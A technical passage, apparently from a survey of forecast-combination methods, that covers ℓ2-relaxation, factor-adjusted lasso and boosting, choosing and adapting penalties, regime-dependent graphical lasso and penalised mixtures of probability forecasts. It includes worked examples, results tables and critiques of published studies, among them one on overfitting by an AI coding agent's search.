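At the optimum, every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. Making the sample covariances exactly equal means fitting noise, so Shi and colleagues require them only to be close. Their method, ℓ2-relaxation, looks for weights that sum to one and minimise

sum over i of wᵢ²

subject to

|(Σw)ᵢ − c| ≤ ε for every forecast i

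Here (Σw)ᵢ is the covariance between forecast i's error and the combined error, c is a common value that the method chooses along with the weights, and ε is the tolerance. The method's name comes from the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

With zero tolerance, the covariances must be equal, and if Σ is invertible, only the usual estimated weights satisfy that condition. With a large enough tolerance, the conditions allow equal weights. The result is then the simple average, because only equal weights achieve 1/K, the smallest possible sum of squares for K weights that sum to one. This happens once the tolerance reaches half the gap between the largest and smallest row averages of Σ. If all the rows have the same sum, the gap is zero and the result is the simple average at any tolerance, which agrees with Elliott's condition for equal weights to be optimal.

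In the pair with variances 1 and 1.1 and covariance 0.95, let w be the weight on the first forecast. The two covariances with the combined error differ by 0.15 − 0.20w, and the tolerance allows a difference of up to 2ε. The method picks the permitted weight closest to one half, which is

w = 0.75 − 10ε

until it reaches 0.5 at ε = 0.025. For two forecasts, this is the same straight path that the egalitarian lasso follows, whereas ridge approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it.

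With more forecasts, the solution has the form

wᵢ = 1/K + sum over j of aⱼ · (Σᵢⱼ − average of column j)

The coefficient aⱼ is zero unless forecast j is at the edge of the tolerance. A forecast's weight therefore depends on how its errors covary with those of the forecasts at the edge, and there may be only a few of these. Two forecasts with similar covariances with the edge forecasts get similar weights, even if their own error variances differ in the sample.

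### Why hidden groups get equal weights

Forecasts often fall into groups because some models use the same predictors and some forecasters share a view of the economy. The person combining the forecasts may not know these groups. Suppose forecasts A and B have identical rows in Σ. Moving weight from A to B then changes none of the covariances with the combined error, so the conditions restrict only their total weight. The method splits that weight equally because an equal split has the smallest sum of squared weights.

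In real data, the rows are never identical, because each forecast has its own noise and the sample adds more. Shi and colleagues prove that the weights still converge to the ideal ones, which are equal within each group. The total absolute difference between the two sets of weights goes to zero as the numbers of forecasts and periods grow, even if there are far more forecasts than periods. The proof assumes that the group pattern dominates Σ, that no group is too small, and that the tolerance shrinks more slowly than the sampling noise. There is no such guarantee for a tolerance chosen by cross-validation, which is how they choose it in practice.

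Ridge also splits the weight equally between two forecasts with identical rows. But it responds to every small difference between sample rows, while ℓ2-relaxation can ignore differences within the tolerance. In plots of the weights from a typical simulated sample, the groups are visible under ℓ2-relaxation but not under ridge or the lasso.

Groups also help explain when it's right to drop some forecasts and average the rest, as the partially egalitarian lasso does. Suppose one variable predicts the outcome, and only 5 of 20 models include it. The errors of those 5 good forecasts are the unpredictable shock, and the errors of the 15 bad ones are the same shock plus the effect of the missing variable. If that effect is uncorrelated with the shock, the covariance between the errors of a good forecast and a bad one equals the variance of the good one's errors. Ignoring estimation error in the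 models, the optimal weights are then 1/5 for each good forecast and zero for each bad one. A different covariance would give the bad group a positive or negative weight.

### How ℓ2-relaxation performed

Shi and colleagues simulated 100 to 300 forecasts in two to six groups, with 50 to 200 past periods. The table covers four settings in which the outcome also contains an unpredictable shock with variance 1, which they subtracted from the mean squared errors. In the approximate settings, forecasts in the same group differ systematically as well as by chance. The lasso and ridge penalties both pull the weights toward equality.

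| Setting | Groups known | Simple average | Zero tolerance | Lasso | Ridge | ℓ2-relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact groups, 100 forecasts, 50 periods | 0.312 | 0.891 | 1.536 | 0.402 | 1.253 | 0.342 |
| Exact groups, 300 forecasts, 200 periods | 0.077 | 4.469 | 0.295 | 0.139 | 0.386 | 0.102 |
| Approximate groups, 100 forecasts, 50 periods | 0.430 | 1.017 | 1.581 | 1.055 | 1.518 | 0.443 |
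| Approximate groups, 300 forecasts, 200 periods | 0.234 | 4.702 | 0.935 | 0.484 | 0.869 | 0.262 |

The method came close to the weights a forecaster would use if they knew the groups, and it beat the lasso in 17 of the 18 settings. The simple average did badly because the design gave the groups very different optimal weights.

The ridge results are not a fair test because the penalties were too light. With 100 forecasts, ridge did worse than the simple average, though a heavy enough penalty would have made the two the same. The largest penalty that Shi and colleagues tried adds 2 to the diagonal of Σ, while each forecast's own noise has a variance of 25. The lasso is a better comparison, but subtracting the shock makes its disadvantage look larger. In the first row, the error of ℓ2-relaxation is 15% lower than the lasso's as reported, but 4% lower when the shock is included.

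Shi and colleagues tested ℓ2-relaxation on euro-area inflation forecasts by 30 members of the European survey from 1999 to 2018, with a rolling window of 40 quarters. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the simple average. The last three columns show ℓ2-relaxation with three estimates of Σ: the sample matrix, a linear blend of the kind described above, and a nonlinear version that adjusts each eigenvalue separately.

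| Horizon | Zero tolerance | Lasso | Ridge | Sample matrix | Linear shrinkage | Nonlinear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.03 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Two years | 1.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

When all three methods used the nonlinear estimate, ℓ2-relaxation was slightly better than the lasso and ridge at one year and much better at two. It was worse than both at one year when it used the plain sample matrix instead, so covariance shrinkage accounts for part of its success. The evidence is also limited, because a 40-quarter window leaves at most 40 forecasts to evaluate and only about five two-year periods that don't overlap. In one typical window, some forecasters had weights below −0.3 and others above 0.4, which could increase forecast errors if their relative skill changed.

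Covariance shrinkage mattered even more in a test on the box-office takings of 94 films, with 95 competing models. Shi and colleagues repeatedly held out 10 to 40 films at random. Using the sample covariance matrix, ℓ2-relaxation had a squared error 7% to 10% below that of an established model-averaging method, and using nonlinear shrinkage, 14% to 31% below. The lasso and ridge did worse than the established method.

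The same mathematics applies to choosing a portfolio with the lowest variance. Tests on 100 US share portfolios from 2001 to 2020 compared ℓ2-relaxation with equal weighting and with portfolios that limit short selling. ℓ2-relaxation had the highest Sharpe ratio (the average excess return divided by its standard deviation) in all three tests with ten-year windows, but in only one of three with five-year windows.

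### Treating the simple average as the common factor

ℓ2-relaxation doesn't need to know what the forecasters have in common. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, assume that the simple average captures it. They split each forecast into the simple average and a deviation, fᵢₜ = f̄ₜ + dᵢₜ. If the weights βᵢ sum to one, the combined forecast is

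f̄ₜ + sum over i of βᵢdᵢₜ

The forecaster estimates the coefficients with a penalised regression of the simple average's past errors, yₜ − f̄ₜ, on the deviations. If the deviations don't help predict those errors, the coefficients shrink to zero and the combined forecast equals the simple average.

The egalitarian lasso and ridge regress the same errors on the forecasts rather than on their deviations from the average. Suppose three forecasters predict 2, 2.5 and 4.5, so the average is 3 and the first deviation is −1. A coefficient of 0.3 on the first forecast adds 0.6 to the average and gives 3.6, with weights that sum to 1.3. The same coefficient on the first deviation subtracts 0.3 and gives 2.7, which is closer to the first forecast.

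The deviations sum to zero in every period, so the final weights sum to one whatever the coefficients are. The weight on forecast i is 1/K + βᵢ minus the average coefficient. In the example, the weights are 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. Unlike in an ordinary lasso, a coefficient of zero therefore doesn't remove a forecast.

### Why correlation misleads the lasso

Lee and Lee also expect the lasso to choose better among deviations than among raw forecasts. They base this on the irrepresentable condition, which Peng Zhao and Bin Yu published in 2006. Roughly, the lasso reliably finds the right variables only if the relevant ones don't predict any irrelevant one too well.

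Suppose a regression needs two forecasts, both with positive coefficients, and their correlation is 0.8. A third forecaster mostly follows the consensus, and their forecast adds no information but has a correlation of 0.92 with each of the other two. When all three forecasts are standardised, regressing the third on the other two gives coefficients of about 0.51 each, which sum to 1.02. One unit of weight on the third forecast can therefore approximately replace 1.02 units on the others. Because the lasso penalises total absolute weight, moving some weight to the third forecast slightly reduces the penalty, so the lasso selects it. More data won't fix this, since the problem comes from the correlations themselves.

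Subtracting the simple average removes most of the correlation. If all K forecasts have equal variances and equal correlations, any two deviations from the average have a correlation of −1/(K − 1), which is about −0.008 for 119 forecasts.

Other common factors can cause the same problem. If half the forecasters respond to oil prices and half don't, the deviations within each half stay correlated. The useful coefficients may also be spread over many forecasts, which violates the lasso's assumption that only a few matter.

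However, the lasso can fail to identify the right forecasters and still produce a good combination, because a follower that closely resembles the relevant forecasts will predict about as well as they do.

### The test on 119 forecasts

Lee and Lee tested the method on five monthly US series: real personal income, two price indexes, industrial production and unemployment. For each series, they built 119 forecasts, each from a regression on one economic predictor over the previous 120 months. They estimated the weights from 480 months of these forecasts and evaluated the combinations over the last 120 months of the data.

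They fitted the coefficients with four methods, including the lasso and ridge. Boosting was the most consistent at one month. It starts from the simple average and corrects it in at most 3,000 small steps. Each step finds the deviation that best explains the remaining errors and moves its coefficient by 0.1% of the least-squares amount. Even if every step went to the same deviation, its coefficient would reach only 95% of the least-squares value, so stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty.

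The table gives mean squared errors relative to the simple average. The partially egalitarian ridge first selects forecasts with a lasso, then shrinks the remaining weights toward equality.

| Series | Unpenalised regression, 1 month | Partially egalitarian ridge, 1 month | Boosted deviations, 1 month | Boosted deviations, 2 months | Boosted deviations, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal income | 1.631 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 1.014 | 1.000 |
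| Consumer price index | 2.064 | 0.867 | 0.883 | 0.929 | 1.005 |
| Consumption price index | 1.516 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.932 | 1.014 |
| Industrial production | 1.539 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 1.086 | 0.961 |
| Unemployment | 1.175 | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.948 |

Unpenalised regression did badly even with 480 months of data. With 119 weights, the formula for estimation error implies a squared error about 33% above the optimum, and four of the five ratios are much worse. Heavy-tailed errors and changing relationships, which the formula leaves out, are likely reasons.

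At one month, the boosted combination reduced the error by 12% to 13% for the price indexes and unemployment, and these gains are significant at the 5% level. The gains for income and industrial production are small and could be due to chance. By three months, most of the advantage had disappeared. Across all four fitting methods, five series and three horizons, 19 of the 60 ratios, all for prices or unemployment, are significantly below one at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about 6. The tests are not independent, since the two price indexes move closely together.

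The partially egalitarian ridge was slightly better than boosted deviations on three of the five series at one month, so the case for factor adjustment can't rest on accuracy alone. The evidence that it improves selection is also mixed. Using deviations instead of raw forecasts lowered the lasso's one-month error for only two of the five series, but boosting's for four. Lee and Lee also tried removing up to two further common factors, which should have helped if these were distorting the selection, but it generally made the forecasts worse. For unemployment at one month, the boosted ratio rose from 0.877 to 1.081 with ordinary factors and to 1.009 with factors chosen for their correlation with the outcome. Lee and Lee suggest that the simple average already captures the most important common factor and that estimating more factors adds noise.

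The design also favours selecting among forecasts. Each forecast uses one predictor, so a simple average of all 119 gives a useful predictor less than 1% of the weight. Professional forecasters combine many sources of information before they answer a survey, so there is less to gain from selecting among their forecasts. Lee and Lee end their data in December 2019 to avoid the pandemic's disruption. Their evaluation therefore covers the 2010s, a decade without a US recession, and does not test how the method performs when a series swings violently.

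## Choosing the penalty and adapting it to change

Every penalty described so far has a strength, λ, which forecasters usually choose by trying several values on past data. This is difficult with a volatile series because there are few past errors, neighbouring errors are often correlated, and a handful of shocks can outweigh all the other errors.

### Why λ is hard to choose

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, the simple average of growth forecasts from the European survey had an RMSE of 2.98 percentage points over the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, but only 1.12 without the four quarters of 2020. Those four quarters account for 87% of the total squared error, so a λ tuned on the whole period would mostly be fitted to the pandemic.

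Candidates are hard to tell apart even without such shocks. In the calm example with ten forecasts and 40 past periods, the best mixture beats the simple average by 0.16 in expected squared error. If the errors are normal and independent, the difference per period has a standard deviation of about 0.65, so the average difference takes about 70 validation periods to reach two standard errors. With the common shock of variance 4, the average difference is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.86, so about 1,900 periods are needed, or nearly 500 years of quarterly data. Overlapping forecasts raise this number further, since 20 quarters of year-ahead forecasts cover only about five separate years.

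Fortunately, an overly strong penalty costs little in such a noisy series, since equal weights are already close to the best mixture.

### Five ways to choose it

The simplest method is a holdout split. For each candidate λ, the forecaster estimates the weights on the early part of the record and measures the errors on the rest. The forecaster then picks the λ with the lowest error and usually re-estimates the weights on the whole record. This method needs enough data for both parts. Lee and Seregina (2022), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, use the last third of each estimation window to choose two penalties, each from six values. Their shortest window has 20 quarters, which leaves about seven for choosing among 36 pairs of penalties.

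Splitting the record also changes how much shrinkage is best. In the calm example, the best s is 0.375 for weights estimated from 40 periods, but 0.51 for weights estimated from the first 27. Someone who tunes s on the split record and then re-estimates the weights from all 40 periods will shrink too much. This may be one reason Wachslander found that cross-validation shrank too much. A ridge λ carries over better, because its best value does not depend on T when the criterion sums the squared errors.

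Rolling-origin validation uses the data more fully:

1. Pick a starting date and, for each candidate λ, estimate the weights from the outcomes known on that date.
2. Combine the forecasts for the next target with each set of weights and record the errors.
3. Move forward one period and repeat until the record ends.
4. Keep the λ with the lowest average squared error and estimate the weights once more from the whole record.

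This matches the forecaster's real situation, but it needs a long record. With 40 quarters of data, a first window of 20 quarters and each target a year beyond the latest known outcome, there are 17 validation errors, which cover little more than four separate years.

An information criterion needs no validation periods. It adds a charge for complexity to the error on the fitted data. For ridge, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

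T · log(average squared residual) + log(T) · (effective number of free weights)

Each contrast between forecasts counts as d/(d + λ) of a free weight, where d is the squared disagreement along that contrast. In the earlier example with forecasts A, B and C, the two contrasts have d equal to 1 and 15, so at λ = 5 they count as 0.92 free weights instead of 2. The forecaster computes the criterion for each λ and chooses the λ with the lowest value. The formula assumes independent, normal errors with constant variance. If 40 overlapping errors contain as much information as 10 independent ones, the formula overstates the evidence for unequal weights about fourfold and leads to too little shrinkage.

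Closed-form rules replace the search with a calculation. Blanc's rule, s = v/(v + b), needs an estimate of b, the cost of equal weights, which is hard to get from a short record. Feng and colleagues avoid estimating b by estimating the weights in one period and calculating s in the next. Let uₜ be the validation error of the estimated weights and aₜ that of the simple average. The mixture's error is uₜ − s(uₜ − aₜ), so the best s is a regression slope:

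s = sum of uₜ(uₜ − aₜ) / sum of (uₜ − aₜ)²

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. If the estimated weights have errors of 2, −1 and 1 and the simple average has errors of 1, 1 and 0, then s is 5/6. Now add one crisis period in which the errors are 6 and 8. The numerator falls from 5 to −7, and s drops to zero. A single shock has turned strong shrinkage into none.

In a test on US share returns, this rule gave an s near one for one-month forecasts and lower values at longer horizons. Two-year returns measured one month apart overlap by 23 months, so the lower values are based on far fewer independent observations.

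The last option is a fixed strong penalty, which the forecaster sets before looking at any validation errors. The table applies s = 0.75 to the ten-forecast example.

| Variance of common shock | Simple average | Fixed s = 0.75 | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.71 |

The fixed value captures at least 64% of the available gain in every row. It fails when the forecasters differ greatly in skill. In one simulation by Claeskens and colleagues, estimated weights had an error variance of 2.28 and equal weights had 2.71. Shrinking the estimated weights three quarters of the way to equality would give about 2.49, which is 9% higher than without shrinkage.

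### Why shuffled cross-validation misleads

Standard cross-validation software often assigns periods to folds at random, fits on all the folds but one, and tests on the remaining fold. With 40 quarters in five folds, a given test quarter has a 97% chance of having at least one neighbour in the fitting data, and annual growth rates for neighbouring quarters cover largely the same period.

Cross-validation with random folds can choose too small a penalty λ. Suppose two forecasters are equally skilled, but one happened to be right about a single unusual year. A random fold holds out one or two quarters of that year and leaves the others in the fitting data. The weights shift toward the lucky forecaster, which lowers the error on the held-out quarters, so validation favours a smaller λ. Random folds can also fit the weights to data from after a change in the series and test them on data from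 before it.

Leaving out whole blocks of time, along with a few quarters on either side, reduces the first problem. Rolling-origin validation avoids both problems if each step uses only outcomes already known. Shuffling does little harm if errors are unrelated over time and Σ is constant.

### When the same periods do several jobs

A similar leak arises when the forecasts, the weights and λ are all fitted on the same periods. Suppose two regressions forecast a series from 100 past periods. One has 2 coefficients, and the other adds 18 for useless predictors. The larger model's average squared error is about 18% lower on the periods used to fit both models, but about 23% higher on new periods. Weights estimated from the errors on the fitting periods would favour the worse model, and choosing λ from those same errors would do little to correct this.

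The remedy is to give each stage later data than the one before. In the December 2024 revision of their paper, Lee and Seregina fit 125 models of US monthly series to the first 240 months. They estimate the weights from 400-month windows of the subsequent forecasts, tune the penalties within those windows, and keep nearly 150 months for evaluation.

Survey forecasts avoid the first leak because people made them before the outcome, but preparing the data can cause another. For the European survey, Lee and Seregina drop forecasters who missed too many rounds over the whole sample and fill the remaining gaps with a random forest, which predicts values from many decision trees. If they fit the forest to the whole panel at once, as their description suggests, some of the filled-in values in the early windows depend on later surveys.

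Trying many rules on the same test periods is also a leak, and *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* measured its effect. An AI coding agent searched for a way to set the penalties of the partially egalitarian lasso in real time, because Diebold and Shin chose their best values with hindsight. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total, all scored on the same 65 quarters up to 2016. The final rule from each search was then tested once on the quarters from 2017 to 2025. The table gives RMSE relative to the simple average.

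| Method | 2000–2016, used in the search | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average of up to 6 forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Search 3 produced the rule closest to the task of choosing λ. The rule used a form of rolling-origin validation, and its 19% gain became a 9% loss on new data. The rules that still showed gains on new data had moved away from tuning. Search 1's rule weighted forecasters by performance, and search 2's ranked them and corrected their bias. None of the gains on new data is significant at the 5% level (one-sided p-values of 0.13 or more for the full period).

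The gain in search 2 is suspiciously large. The searches started from Diebold and Shin's code, which may use outcomes that were not yet known when the forecasts were made. Bias correction would benefit greatly from those outcomes. The later test used the same timing, so it would not expose the problem. The training data for the agent's language model may also have included information about 2017–2025, as the paper acknowledges.

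### Short windows and discounted errors

When relationships change, a short estimation window discards misleading old errors but makes the weights noisier. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) describes a window of about two thirds of the record as a common choice, though the best length depends on the series.

Consider two forecasts whose optimal weight takes a random step each quarter. Let q be the variance of the step, G the average squared gap between the forecasts, and V the error variance under the optimal weights. With a window of n quarters, the estimated weights add roughly

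V/n + nqG/3

to the expected squared error. The first term is estimation noise, and the second comes from using out-of-date weights. Their sum is smallest at

n = √(3V/(qG))

If V and G are both 1 and the weight typically moves by 0.05 a quarter, the best window is about 35 quarters. Raising V to 4 lengthens it to 69, while doubling the typical step to 0.10 shortens it to 17. The best window is therefore longer after a large unpredictable shock and shorter when relationships are changing. If V rises to 4 and the step doubles at the same time, the best window is again 35 quarters, but the estimated weights add four times as much error as in the first case. Equal weights add none of this error, so the case for shrinking toward them is stronger.

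Discounting lets old errors fade instead of dropping them all at once. With a discount factor δ slightly below one, the egalitarian ridge criterion becomes

sum over t of δ^(T−t) · (yₜ − w′fₜ)² + λ · (sum over i of (wᵢ − 1/K)²)

At δ = 0.95, an error loses half its influence in about 14 quarters, and a long discounted record contains about as much information as 39 equally weighted quarters.

Discounting also changes the effect of λ. The discount factors sum to at most 1/(1 − δ), however long the record, which is 20 at δ = 0.95 and 10 at δ = 0.90. The penalty stays the same size, so it shrinks the weights more as δ falls. Suppose two forecasts have a squared gap of 0.5 in every quarter, the unpenalised weight on the first is 0.9, and λ is 5. The penalised weight is 0.70 at δ = 0.95 and 0.63 at δ = 0.90. A forecaster who tunes δ and λ separately may therefore shrink the weights more than intended.

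In their 2024 revision, Lee and Seregina follow earlier research and fix the discount factor at 0.98, which leaves fewer choices to make. They apply the factor to the errors before squaring them, so a squared error from ten years ago counts about 20% as much as the newest one.

### Penalising changes in the weights

Another way to follow change is to penalise movement from one period's weights to the next:

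sum over t of [ (yₜ − wₜ′fₜ)² + λ‖wₜ − (1/K)1‖² + γ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖² ]

A large γ keeps the weights nearly constant, while a small one lets them follow recent errors. The squared penalty spreads a change in the weights over several periods. An absolute-value penalty, as in the lasso, tends to keep the weights fixed for a while and then let them jump.

For two forecasts, a simple version updates the weight each period and leaves earlier weights alone. With D the sum of squared gaps in the current window and ŵ the unpenalised weight, the new weight on forecast 1 is

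w = (Dŵ + 2λ · ½ + 2γ · previous weight) / (D + 2λ + 2γ)

In the earlier example, with D = 10, ŵ = 0.9 and λ = 5, a weight that starts at 0.50 goes straight to 0.70 if there is no penalty on change. With γ = 10, it goes to 0.60, then 0.65, then 0.675, covering half the remaining distance each time. The penalty on change slows the adjustment, but of the two penalties only λ affects the final weight. Slower adjustment means that a single unusual window moves the weights less, but also that the forecaster responds late to a real change.

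### Updating online

Online methods adjust the weights after each outcome without refitting the past. Let uₜ be the latest combined error, yₜ − wₜ′fₜ, and f̄ₜ the simple average. An update with a pull toward equal weights is

new wᵢ = (1 − κ) · [wᵢ + η · uₜ · (fᵢₜ − f̄ₜ)] + κ/K

Here η sets the size of the step and κ the strength of the pull. Suppose two forecasters with equal weights predict 2 and 4, and the outcome is 4. The combined error is 1, and with η = 0.1 the weights move to 0.40 and 0.60. A pull of κ = 0.1 brings them back to 0.41 and 0.59.

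If the outcome had been 14, the same update would have produced weights of −0.49 and 1.49, even though both forecasters missed by at least 10. In a series with large shocks, whoever combines the forecasts therefore needs to cap the step or divide it by a measure of recent volatility.

A related method multiplies each weight by a number that shrinks as the forecaster's latest squared error grows, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then mixes in a share κ of equal weights. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced this kind of sharing in the 1990s. It keeps every weight at or above κ/K, which helps a forecaster who becomes the best after a long poor spell to regain weight quickly. If each new outcome raises their weight by half relative to the current leader's, they catch up in about 13 periods from a weight of 0.005, compared with about 34 from a weight of one in a million.

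The Weather Company used to combine weather forecasts with DICast, a system that adjusted its weights by gradient steps after each observation. Williams, Neilley and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus Forecasting using Constrained, Regularized Regression*, replaced it with ridge regression that discounts older errors and can favour a preferred set of weights. DICast needed little storage and adapted to changes in the weather models, but it could not easily handle missing forecasts or undo the effect of a faulty observation. Refitting from a stored history solves both problems. The conference abstract reports that the new method performed better than DICast in tests of temperature forecasts covering more than 1,200 US sites over several seasons, but it gives no error figures, so the size of the gain is unclear.

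### Different weights for different regimes

The relationships between forecasters can change abruptly, for example in a financial crisis. Lee and Seregina's regime-dependent factor graphical lasso, which works on the error covariance matrix, estimates separate weights for the periods before and after such a break and penalises the difference between them.

**Removing the common errors.** They write the vector of forecast errors as

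eₜ = Bhₜ + εₜ

where hₜ contains the common factors, B measures how strongly each forecaster's error responds to them, and εₜ is the remainder. They estimate the factors by principal components, which finds the directions in which the errors vary most. An information criterion sets the number of factors, usually one for the survey.

**Estimating the links that remain.** Let S be the sample covariance matrix of the remainders and Ω the inverse covariance matrix to estimate. The graphical lasso minimises

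trace(SΩ) − log det Ω + τ · (sum over i ≠ j of |Ωᵢⱼ|)

The first two terms measure fit under a normal distribution, and the third sets many off-diagonal entries to zero. A zero means that two forecasters' remainders are unrelated once the other remainders are known. Lee and Seregina also scale the penalty to account for differences in the size of the remainders.

The order of these two stages matters. In the earlier example of ten forecasts whose errors all have a correlation of 0.9, each of the 45 pairs has a non-zero entry in the inverse of the full covariance matrix, so a method for finding zeros is unsuitable. Subtracting the common error first leaves uncorrelated remainders, so all 45 entries become zero.

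**Computing the weights.** The inverse of the full covariance matrix is

Σ⁻¹ = Ω − ΩB(H⁻¹ + B′ΩB)⁻¹B′Ω

where H is the covariance matrix of the common factors. The usual formula for optimal weights then applies. A very large τ does not necessarily lead to equal weights. If all the forecasters respond equally to a single factor, it gives each a weight proportional to the inverse of their remainder's variance.

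**Allowing for regimes.** With nⱼ quarters in regime j, the method chooses the matrices Ωⱼ together to minimise

sum over j of [ nⱼ(trace(SⱼΩⱼ) − log det Ωⱼ) + α · (sum of |off-diagonal entries of Ωⱼ|) ] + β · (sum over j of ‖Ωⱼ − Ωⱼ₋₁‖²)

where the last sum starts with the second regime. Setting β to zero fits the regimes separately, while a very large β makes them share one matrix. A new regime has a small nⱼ, so the penalty pulls it more strongly toward the old one until more data arrive. The 2024 version also lets B change at the break, by giving earlier quarters less weight when estimating it.

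In the 2022 test, Lee and Seregina combined European survey forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2019. They used 30 to 50 forecasters and rolling windows of 20 to 50 quarters. Each series had one break, in 2008 or early 2009. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the simple average.

| Series and method | 20 quarters | 30 quarters | 40 quarters | 50 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
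| GDP growth, one regime | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| GDP growth, two regimes | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Inflation, one regime | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Inflation, two regimes | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Unemployment, one regime | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Unemployment, two regimes | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The two-regime ratios for unemployment with 20 to 40 quarters are calculated from the paper's printed errors, because its printed ratios of 0.77 to 0.82 do not match those errors.

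Without the penalty on Ω, the factor method had 3.6 to more than 14 times the simple average's squared error for GDP growth. Allowing two regimes helped for growth and inflation but not for unemployment. Lee and Seregina attribute this exception to the lack of a clear change in the variance of unemployment. The gains for growth fell as the windows got longer, but the longer windows start their evaluation later and so cover different years, which means the results do not show that short windows are better.

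The inflation improvement looks too large to come from regimes alone. With a 20-quarter window, at most 19 of the 61 windows can span the break. The others contain only one regime, yet the overall ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.53. The two versions also use different methods to choose the penalty, BIC in one and a holdout split in the other, so tuning may explain part of the gap. The significance tests are little help in judging the gap, because they include p-values below one in a billion for unemployment from a few dozen overlapping forecasts, which is hard to believe.

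Another concern is that Lee and Seregina picked the break dates with hindsight, by looking at the full series. Their 2024 version estimates up to three breaks and extends the survey data to 2024. The regime method was among the statistically best models for growth and inflation at most window lengths, while the one-regime version again did better for unemployment.

The revised paper also tests regimes that can recur, defined by whether the outcome is above or below its average over the previous four quarters. These did better than fixed break dates for inflation and unemployment. But a quarter's regime depends on the same outcome that the survey forecasts, so a forecaster working in real time must guess the coming regime or assume that the latest known one will continue.

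Lee and Seregina argue that their method must outperform one that uses only data from after the break, since β = 0 is among the values they try. That holds for the validation quarters used to choose β but isn't guaranteed for new quarters. They also limit the method to breaks that have already happened. As they note in a 2023 version of their paper, a break near the end of the sample is hard to detect, and even a forecaster who finds it has only a few observations to estimate the new weights from.

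## Combining probability forecasts with penalties

Weights that adapt to change still produce only a single number, a point forecast, and for a volatile series the likely size of the error can matter as much as the forecast itself. Suppose the point forecast of the next evening's electricity price is 80 euros on two different days. On one, the price will almost certainly fall between 70 and 90 euros. On the other, it has a 5% chance of exceeding 300. A power company would bid differently on the two days. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) describes a gradual shift from point forecasts to full distributions, which companies use for bidding, managing portfolios and buying reserve capacity.

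A probability forecast may list either probabilities for ranges of outcomes or quantiles, such as the level that tomorrow's price has a 95% chance of staying below. Penalties work with both, but a distribution has no single error to square, so the forecaster needs another measure of fit.

### Scoring a probability forecast

A score is proper if forecasters can expect their best result by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that inflation has a 70% chance of exceeding 2%. If the score were the probability they gave to the actual outcome, reporting 70% would score 0.58 on average and reporting 100% would score 0.70, so the score would reward exaggeration. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Reporting 70% then scores −0.61 on average, while reporting 90% scores −0.76. Reporting 100% carries a 30% risk of a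 score of minus infinity.

The log score ignores how a forecast spreads the rest of its probability. The ranked score takes this into account by comparing cumulative probabilities. For each range, it squares the difference between the forecast probability of an outcome in that range or below and the actual result, which is 0 or 1, and adds up the squares. Lower is better. In this example inflation turns out to be 2.4%:

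| Forecast | Below 1% | 1–2% | 2–3% | Above 3% | Log score | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.26 |

The log scores are equal because both forecasts gave the outcome a probability of 0.5. Forecast A has the better ranked score because more of its remaining probability was close to the outcome.

### Why the weights must stay on the simplex

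The usual way to combine probability forecasts is a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities forecasters give to each range of outcomes. In *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, Diebold, Shin and Boyuan Zhang explain why the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, although weights on point forecasts need not meet either condition.

Negative weights can produce negative probabilities. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) to the same three ranges. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 sum to one, but the mixture gives the lowest range a probability of −0.05. If the weights don't have to sum to one, no set of weights maximises the log score, because doubling every weight adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score in every period.

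A mixture can beat every forecaster in it. Suppose forecaster A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 in half of all periods and 0.05 in the other half, while forecaster B always gives it 0.2. Their average log scores are −1.84 and −1.61. With a weight of one third on A, the mixture gives the outcome 0.30 or 0.15 and scores −1.55. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one forecaster has the true model, so after 20 periods it would put about 99% of the weight on B and lose most of this gain.

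### Penalties on the mixture weights

Since the simplex constraint already acts as a hidden lasso, Diebold, Shin and Zhang add penalties that pull the weights toward equality. With pₖₜ as the probability that forecaster k gave to the actual outcome in period t, they minimise

−sum over t of log(sum over k of wₖpₖₜ) + λ · P(w)

One choice for P(w) is the egalitarian ridge penalty. In the example with A and B, setting λ = 5 with 20 periods of data raises A's weight from 0.33 to 0.42.

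For the entropy penalty, P(w) is minus the sum of log wₖ. Halving a weight adds 0.69λ to the penalty term, however small the weight already is, so no weight reaches zero. The matching Dirichlet prior has density proportional to the product of the wₖ^(α−1). Minus the logarithm of this product is α − 1 times the entropy penalty, so the most probable weights are the penalised ones with λ = α − 1. With 20 forecasters, λ = 5 corresponds to a prior belief that each weight is 0.05, give or take about 0.02.

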